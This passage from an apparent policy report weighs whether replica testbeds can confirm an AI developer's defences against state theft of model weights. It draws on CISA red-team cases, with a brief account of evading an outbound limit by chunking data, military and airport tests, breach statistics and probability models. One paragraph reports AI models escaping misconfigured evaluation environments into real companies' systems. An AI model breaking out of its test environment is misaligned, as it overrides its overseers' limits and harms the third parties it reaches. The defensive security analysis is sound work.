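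Near the end, the team deliberately made its activity easier to detect to see how the operator would respond. In one trial, it tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. Something, probably a proxy server, blocked the first attempt, but the team got the data out by splitting it into 100-megabyte blocks. The operator didn't cut off the connection until hours later. Two terabytes of weights would take 20,000 such blocks, which would give the defenders many more chances to notice. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory should test an outbound limit with small transfers as well as large ones.

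In another trial, the team created new accounts with full administrator rights. The operator had an alert for this, but it was switched off. The staff switched it on, and it worked when the team repeated the trial. A replica with the alert on would have passed the first trial.

### What a replica would have caught

The same causes appear in both tests:

| Cause | Federal agency | Infrastructure operator |
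|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | Web server unpatched for three months | Old web software that managers chose to keep |
| Setting | Several firewalls misconfigured or switched off | File-store limit switched off; new firewall not blocking anything |
| Credential | Readable passwords over eight years old | 61 private keys and a readable password |
| Trust relationship | Logins that led into partner agencies | Poor separation between the public-facing and internal networks |
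| Alarm | Security software's alerts not always reviewed | Phishing alert unread; another alert switched off |

CISA does not describe using a zero-day in either test. A replica would have revealed the unpatched software and the file store's weak setting if the laboratory had copied the exact versions and settings. But it would have contained only substitutes for the real passwords and keys, and both teams relied mainly on credentials to get from their first machine to the rest of the network.

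The laboratory could leave substitute keys in the same places where real ones had been carelessly left, but somebody would first have to search the live network to find the real ones. A developer that had done that search could simply remove them.

The leftover web shell would have been even harder to reproduce, because a server rebuilt from the operator's official software wouldn't have had it. The laboratory could have reproduced it only by copying the server's actual disk.

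These two cases can't show how common such weaknesses are. CISA publishes only some of its results, and neither organisation was an AI developer. The operator had also asked to be tested, which may mean it took security more seriously than most. But in a 2022 test of a large infrastructure organisation with what CISA (2023) called a "mature cyber posture", CISA's team still gained lasting access and moved between several sites.

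### Military systems in use

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests in which military personnel use weapons and networks under realistic conditions. New systems normally reach this stage after their developers have tested them. In the 2010s, DOT&E reported that operational tests kept revealing flaws that could make a mission fail. Attacks during military exercises also kept exposing previously undetected flaws.

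DOT&E wrote in its report for fiscal 2022 that years of its own assessments supported the assumption behind "zero trust" security, which is that an enemy has already broken into the network. The following year, DOT&E found that fairly simple attacks delivered by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions. A replica inside a shielded room would not be exposed to such attacks unless the testers put a radio in with it.

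A laboratory can test what happens when someone plugs a device into a server, but testers have to visit the data centre to learn whether a guard would let that person reach it. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), special teams carried out nine missions that year to see whether an intruder who got into a secure facility could then get into its computers. They found weaknesses that made this possible at several facilities.

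DOT&E's public summaries show that operational tests still find serious flaws after earlier testing. Some of this is due to the extra time and attention any new test brings, so a second laboratory test might have found some of the same flaws. The summaries don't compare a system's laboratory results with its operational ones, so they can't show how large the difference usually is.

### Airport body scanners

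Airport security is a rare case in which the government has tested the same kind of equipment both in a laboratory and in use by ordinary staff. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for relying on laboratory results to judge its body scanners. The GAO objected that these results didn't measure how well the scanners, the officers operating them and their procedures worked together.

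The following year, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case, an investigator set off an alarm and an officer patted him down but missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

The 96% failure rate cannot all be attributed to the difference between the laboratory and the airport. The scanners' laboratory detection rates are secret, so nobody outside the government can calculate that difference. The investigators also knew more about checkpoints than most smugglers do. After further covert tests that year, the department's inspector general blamed the technology as well as procedures and human error, so better laboratory tests might have found part of the problem.

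The officer who missed the explosive is the more useful comparison for an AI developer. The alarm had worked, so the equipment would have passed a test on its own. A laboratory testing a replica can check that an alarm goes off when altered firmware loads. It can't tell whether the developer's night shift would take the alarm seriously unless the developer lends the laboratory its staff and doesn't tell them when to expect an attack.

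### What breach statistics show

Statistics on real breaches cover far more organisations than red-team reports do, but in much less detail. The best-known source is the annual report by Verizon, the American telecommunications company. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

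This is weaker evidence for replica tests, which are good at finding flaws in software, than it seems. Credentials fell to 13% partly because Verizon began counting pretexting (inventing a story to deceive someone) separately. Security Point Break (2026) mentions this change, which makes it hard to say how much attackers' behaviour shifted. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* explains that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws mainly to organisations falling behind on patches, and less to AI. A developer can find missed patches without a secret laboratory.

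These percentages also cover only how attackers first got in. CISA's test of the federal agency could have counted as an exploited flaw, even though the team needed a phishing email and old passwords to take over the Windows network. If they covered every step of an attack, credentials would probably rank much higher.

SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in Verizon's sample, up from 12,195 the year before. Verizon collects them from its own investigations and from other security companies, police forces and industry groups. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the breaches all happened between November 2024 and October 2025, so they predate the AI models that found so many flaws in 2026. The sample also excludes breaches that nobody discovered. Most victims were presumably ordinary organisations attacked by criminals, so the statistics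 provide little evidence about OC5.

### Leaks and intrusions at AI developers

No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve a state stealing a frontier model's weights from a developer's servers. The known incidents are mostly smaller and more embarrassing.

In January 2025, Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone on the internet could read without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. That spring, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a key to its private models on a code-sharing site, and that the key had worked for about two months. In August, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left for OpenAI.

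OpenAI announced in November 2025 that attackers had broken into Mixpanel, a supplier of usage statistics, and taken the names and email addresses of some of OpenAI's customers. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, when it released an update. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the software.

| Incident | Cause | Could a replica have exposed it? |
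|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's database | Server setting | Yes, if the copy included that server and its network settings |
| xAI's published key | Credential | No |
| xAI's former engineer (alleged) | Insider | No, though a copy could show what someone with his access could take |
| OpenAI's customer data | Supplier | No |
| Claude Code's source code | Release process | Perhaps, if the copy included the release system |

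Even for DeepSeek's database, a replica would have been a slow and expensive way to find the problem, because Wiz found it by looking at the company's public internet addresses. The list is also biased towards mistakes that outsiders can see. It wouldn't include an attack that quietly altered a server's firmware, which is the kind a replica is best suited to test.

Between July and September 2026, it emerged that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had reached the systems of real companies during evaluations. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, and attributed this to misconfigured evaluations. The environment its engineers had built differed from the one they had intended, and the models could get out. Someone testing a replica built from the intended design would have found no way out.

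An agency could make the same mistake, so someone who didn't build its laboratory should check that it is sealed before the first attack.

### Human routes

A foreign intelligence service can also recruit people. For the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 20 experts how an adversary might steal the techniques and know-how behind a developer's models. The report identifies 44 methods of attack, including bribery, blackmail, seduction and getting an agent hired. At a workshop in May 2025, participants consistently treated human intelligence operations as the most serious category of threat.

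The experts thought some methods would work even for OC1, the weakest class of attacker, which RAND defines as roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000. These included using exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees, and tricking current staff. Such methods succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. The experts also thought poisoned software components would work for OC1 attackers, and a laboratory could test this method. They thought weak attackers would find it much harder to tamper with hardware before delivery.

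The report is about ideas, which are much easier to steal than weights. A researcher can give away an important technique in a short conversation, but can't pass on a terabyte of weights that way. Human routes therefore probably matter less for weights, but they still matter a great deal because an employee can hand over a password or plug in a device. The ratings are also judgements by a small group of experts, who gave yes-or-no answers about whether each method was feasible. The researchers combined these answers into a five-point scale.

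A replica test can examine part of the threat from bribed employees. The laboratory can give the attackers an ordinary engineer's login and see whether they reach the weights, which would show the developer how much damage one bribed employee could do. The laboratory would have to study the developer's staff to find out how easily a spy could bribe one of them.

### What live tests leave out

Live tests also have serious gaps, including attacks through people. A red team can send phishing emails to a company's employees, but it can't ethically blackmail or seduce them. A test of OC5 on a live network would still leave out some of what a foreign intelligence service would do.

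Live testers also have to avoid causing harm, which can change the result. When CISA's team found the web shell at the infrastructure operator, it reported it immediately because a real attacker could have used it too. The warning prompted the defenders to search, and they detected much of the team's activity on the Linux servers. Without the warning, they might have noticed far less. They had removed the team from all but four machines when the organisers told them to stop blocking it so that the test could continue. The later results therefore show what the defenders could see, but not whether they could have stopped the attack.

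The team also ran short of time. It reached a control panel for the operator's industrial equipment but left it alone, partly for that reason. In a laboratory, an agency could have spent another month on a replica of the panel and broken it without affecting anyone's service.

The military's red teams work under similar limits. DOT&E describes efforts to get them faster approval to work on sensitive networks, and to expand the attacks they may use without putting missions at undue risk. The teams also lack people and tools. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, its summary for fiscal 2019, warned of a widening gap between the teams and the states they were supposed to imitate, and the office still reported shortages of staff and resources for 2022. DOT&E has since lost staff, and in June 2026 the GAO found that the cuts had limited its capacity to oversee tests, according to Legis1. If the Pentagon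 can't find enough skilled attackers for its own networks, an AI developer could wait a long time for a live test by a team at the OC5 level.

Some conditions can't be created live. The Pentagon tested its F-35 fighter partly in a simulator because it could not stage scenarios with as many threats in open-air flights. Its testing office, DOT&E, called the simulator critical to an adequate test of the aircraft. A replica similarly lets testers destroy accelerators or corrupt every controller on a rack to see what happens, which no developer would allow on a cluster serving customers.

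But in its report for 2025, DOT&E calls for continuous checks of simulations, including comparisons between their predictions and the results of physical tests. For a replica, the equivalent would be to try some of the same attacks on the developer's live network and see whether they produce the same results.

An agency could test a live network without risking its secret tools. CISA's teams gained extensive access with known flaws and other people's passwords, as the NSA's team did with public tools in Eligible Receiver 97. A team on the live network could use similar methods to look for stray credentials, wrong settings and unread alarms, and report where the network differed from the developer's records. The laboratory could then correct its replica before the agency's own team attacked it with classified tools.

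## How far a replica result supports a claim about the developer

If a team gets the marker out of the replica, the developer very probably has a real weakness, provided that the software and firmware versions, the settings, and the team's starting access match the deployed system. The developer can check these fairly quickly because it only has to compare the parts that the attack used. For example, if the team got in through one version of the management controller's firmware, the developer can look up how many live controllers run that version and who can reach them. This check guards against results that depend on faults in the replica, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range.

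A failed attack shows only that this team did not succeed against this copy. The defences may be sound, but the team may have missed a flaw, or the live system may have one that the copy lacks. To rule out a flaw found only in the live system, the developer would have to compare every part of that system with the copy, since nobody knows where such a flaw would be.

A developer would probably commission a replica test to support a claim that it had reached SL5. RAND says that a system at one of the four lower levels "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers, but says more cautiously that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". A failed attack can make the SL5 claim more plausible, to a degree that depends on which attacks the test covered and how good the team was at finding flaws.

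### Which attacks a replica can test

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to stealing a model's weights. It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. The table sorts them by how well a replica could test them. This sorting is the report's own, not RAND's. It assumes the largest replica described earlier, a small cluster with its identity and deployment systems, and uses the following rule:

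- **Fully:** the team can try the attack on the copy, and only the copied hardware, software and settings determine whether it works.
- **Partly:** the team can try the attack, but its success against the live system also depends on something the copy lacks, such as real passwords, the real model or the developer's staff.
- **Not at all:** the attack targets people, buildings, outside companies or objects that the copy doesn't include.

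| RAND's category | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Patched flaws on machines nobody updated; incompletely patched flaws; single zero-days; zero-days at scale | | |
| Compromising credentials | | Password guessing; extending access already gained | Social engineering; exposed credentials |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication; flaws in the access-control code | Deliberate backdoors; stolen secrets that undermine a protocol | |
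| Bypassing the main security system | | Wrong settings; less secure ways to log in | Extra copies of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | Tampering with the AI supply chain; prompts that trigger code; model extraction; model distillation | |
| Unusual access to data or networks | | Crossing into isolated networks; side channels; wiretaps | |
| Physical access | Breaking hardware protections | Planted USB sticks and similar devices | Reaching the servers; devices kept elsewhere; defeating locks and cameras; armed break-in; military takeover |
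| Supply chain | | Equipment and services; third-party code | Vendors with access |
| Human intelligence | | | Bribes; extortion; planted job candidates; leverage over the company; access the company approves |
| **Total** | **8** | **16** | **14** |

The table excludes tests that start from assumed access, such as a bribed engineer's login, because if they counted, a replica would partly cover nearly every vector.

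Some of the placements are debatable. If a supplier has put a backdoor in an encryption product, the replica will contain it too, but the testers may not be able to use it without a secret key that only the backdoor's creator has. Model extraction and distillation use a model's answers to work out its weights or to train an imitation. They depend on the real model, but the replica contains only a stand-in. A laboratory that also bought the same electronic locks the developer uses could test some attacks on them.

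The count of eight out of 38 understates how useful replicas are, because the vectors aren't equally important. RAND's descriptions suggest that at least six are within reach mostly of states or attackers with similar resources: zero-days at scale, weak encryption or authentication, deliberate backdoors, stolen protocol secrets, breaking hardware protections, and military takeover. A replica can test three of these fully and two partly, but it can't test military takeover. Replicas are therefore most useful for testing the attacks that commercial testers find hardest to imitate. But they can't test any of the human intelligence vectors, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

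RAND also warns that different attack vectors can be separate paths to the weights, so strong defences in one category don't make up for gaps in another. For example, if a researcher has left a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, a thief can take that copy without defeating an accelerator's security.

### An example with fifteen routes

Some invented numbers show what happens when a developer closes only some of the paths. Suppose an attacker has ten routes through flaws in components, each with a 5% chance of working, and five routes through people or configuration mistakes, each with a 10% chance. If the routes are independent, the attacker fails only when all fifteen fail:

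Chance of a breach = 1 − (0.95¹⁰ × 0.90⁵) ≈ 65%

If a replica test leads to fixes that cut the chance of a breach through each component route to 1%, the overall chance of a breach falls to about 47%. If the developer removed those routes entirely, the overall chance would still be 41% because of the other five routes.

| Each component route | Each human or configuration route | Chance of a breach |
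|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 65% |
| 1% | 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 10% | 41% |
| 5% | 2% | 46% |
| 1% | 2% | 18% |

Cutting the human and configuration routes in the same proportion, from 10% to 2%, would help about as much as fixing the components. Fixing the components lowers the chance of a breach by 18 percentage points on its own, but by 28 points if the developer has already made those cuts. A replica test is therefore more useful to a developer that also tests its live network and staff.

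The total chance of a breach depends heavily on the assumption that the routes are independent. They might not be, because how many are open at once could depend on how careful the security team is. The total could be as low as 10% if the routes were always open at the same times, and would be 100% if no two were ever open together. The example also covers only one operation. A state that fails this year can try again next year, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises when attackers make many attempts.

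### How reassuring a failed attack should be

Suppose, in another invented example, that experts think there is an 80% chance that a system has a flaw OC5 could exploit, and that one test by the team has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Of 100 such systems, 80 have a flaw, and the team breaks into 40 of them. It fails on the other 40 and on the 20 without a flaw. So 40 of the 60 systems that survive the test are still vulnerable, and a failed attack lowers the chance of a flaw only from 80% to about 67%.

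That calculation assumes a perfect copy. If the copy contains the flaw with probability 0.7, the team breaks into only 28 of the 80 vulnerable systems. Of the 72 systems that survive, 52 are vulnerable, or 72%.

In general, let p be the chance of a flaw before the test, f the chance that the copy contains it, and d the chance that the team finds a flaw the copy contains. Then:

Chance of a flaw after a failed attack = p(1 − fd) / (1 − pfd)

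With p at 80%, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the team finds a flaw in the copy | Perfect copy | Copy contains the flaw with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 72% |
| 90% | 29% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 55% |

Making the replica more accurate adds a lot to a test by a very good team but little to a test by a mediocre one, which would miss many flaws anyway. Even if a team that never missed anything found no flaw in the less accurate replica, the chance of a flaw in the developer's system would still be at least 55%, and repeating the test on that replica would not lower it. An agency that plans to use its best people and tools should therefore spend a lot on making the replica accurate.

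The conclusion also depends on how likely people thought a flaw was before the test, and experts disagree about how secure these systems can be. Some told RAND that its SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker. Others claimed that no system could be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. Suppose a team with a 50% chance of finding a flaw, if there is one, fails on a perfect copy. Someone who was 99% sure of a flaw should still be 98% sure, while someone who was 20% sure should drop to 11%. The same test could therefore satisfy one expert and barely change another's mind, with both reasoning correctly.

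Nobody knows the value of d for an agency's team. Planting known flaws in the replica would give an estimate, but it would probably be too high, because planted flaws may be easier to find than those the developer's engineers overlooked.

### Chains, shared flaws and missing tools

Both examples assume that an attack needs only one route or flaw. Many real attacks need a chain of several flaws, which can make a replica test more or less valuable than the examples suggest.

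Suppose that in three of the five human and configuration routes, the intruder also needs a component flaw to get from a stolen login to the weights. If the developer removes every component flaw, it closes those three routes too, and the chance of a breach falls from 65% to 19% rather than to 41%. This is the best argument for testing components even when most intruders get in through people. It applies especially to the accelerators, which could protect the weights after everything else had failed.

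Layers can also make a defence look stronger than it is. RAND recommends two independent layers for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. Again using invented percentages, if each of eight layers had a 30% chance of failing, an attacker would get through all of them about once in 15,000 attempts. But RAND expects capable states to have many zero-days at once, and argues that defending against an attacker with 50 is a very different problem from defending against one with two. If a large stock raised the chance for each layer to 80%, the attacker would get through all eight about 17% of the time. A laboratory that tests the layers one by one should multiply the results only if the layers are independent, which rules out layers that run the same firmware.

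Chains also complicate reports of successful attacks. A team that takes over the management controller but can't break the accelerator hasn't stolen anything. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. It doesn't count running code on a random company device that has no useful permissions. An agency could use the same definition, as long as it also reported which steps the team had left.

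When several developers use the same part, their risks are linked. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw in its controller. If they use different controllers, there is about a 23% chance that at least one developer has a flaw, but it's very unlikely that all five do. If they use the same controller, there is a 5% chance that all five have the flaw. One laboratory test can then help all of them. But if the team misses the flaw, all five will be falsely reassured, and repeating the test for each developer with the same team and tools would add little.

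Leaving the agency's best tools out of the test might lower the team's chance of finding a flaw from 50% to 30%. A failed attack on a perfect copy would then lower the chance of a flaw only from 80% to 74%, and on the less accurate copy only to 76%, so the developer would learn almost nothing. The agency should at least tell the developer's cleared staff whether it held anything back, even if it can't describe the tools.

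### Combining a replica with live tests

The agency's team could share its results with a team testing the developer's live network without sharing its tools. If the agency's team takes over the replica's management controller, the developer could give the second team control of one live controller through an ordinary administrator's login. From this starting point, which testers call an assumed foothold, the second team would try to reach the weights. The test would show whether the real network contains the intruder and whether anyone notices, while the classified tool stays in the laboratory. This handover would connect Nevo's hardware testbeds and live exercises.

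An assumed foothold leaves out any detectable activity the real tool would cause while breaking in, so the developer may be more likely to detect a real attack than the live test suggests. If the agency asks for a foothold on a particular controller, the people running the exercise may also guess that it can break into that controller. The agency could hide this by also asking for footholds on several parts its team had failed to break into.

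Findings should go the other way too, so that the laboratory can correct the replica and repeat the attacks that each correction affects.

The developer also needs to know how many of its machines match the replica. RAND's SL3 measures include frequent comparisons between live machines and an approved baseline, called a "gold image". The version the laboratory attacked could serve as that baseline, and attestation could automatically check the live machines' firmware and software against it. If 9,700 of 10,000 servers match, the result applies to those 9,700, and an attacker can try to get in through the other 300.

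Attestation doesn't cover firewall rules, user accounts or forgotten machines, so people would still have to audit those. For SL4, RAND also recommends regular automatic and manual attempts to send weights out of the live system. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurs about 300 times a year on classified networks that run automatic tests of this kind. If networks built to hold secrets differ this often from their designs, an AI developer's network probably will too.

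A result also becomes weaker evidence as the developer updates its systems. If each monthly update had a 10% chance of opening a new route for attackers, there would be a 47% chance of at least one new route after six months. Claims based on a replica test should therefore have an expiry date, which the laboratory can extend by retesting whatever has changed. An honest claim would state the versions tested, the date, the attacking team's starting access and time limit, and the share of live machines that matched the replica. Customers could understand that more easily than the label "government-tested".

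### How other industries combine checks

Regulators in other industries also have to judge many sites without inspecting everything. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the power grid, payment cards, health records and government contractors. Many of these regimes check everyone lightly and use the results to decide where to look more closely. Nuclear operators, for example, must report performance figures and security events, and the regulator concentrates its inspections on recurring or serious problems. The rules for payment cards and for cloud services used by the federal government rely on automated scans in a similar way.

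An AI programme could copy this arrangement. Attestation and scans would cover every server, the laboratory would attack the most important parts, and live teams would visit the sites where the scans or the laboratory had found problems.

When an AI developer says its cluster matches the tested replica, somebody else should check a sample of the machines. The study describes two cases where self-assessment was unreliable. For years, the US health department relied mainly on healthcare organisations to assess their own security, and when it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors confirm their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules, until a 2019 audit found some without multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). It now requires independent assessments for many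 contractors.

Independent checks can fail too. Mitch and colleagues cite research on the scanners that check compliance with the payment card rules. Some scanners didn't consistently detect known flaws, so companies sometimes received certificates despite serious weaknesses. In the earlier formula, d was low, and certification didn't take that into account.

The study also sketches a hypothetical law under which the AI developers that used the most computing power to train their models would have to write a security plan for defending against nation-states. Inspectors would compare the plan with what the developer did, and red teams from the NSA or CISA would attack the developer's systems. The sketch doesn't include a replica test, but one would fit in easily. The laboratory would use the plan to determine which versions and settings to copy, and the inspectors could check that the site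 matched.

This would combine laboratory and site checks under one regulator, but there is little evidence on how well such combinations work. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on the security of regulated organisations to tell which approaches protect them best.
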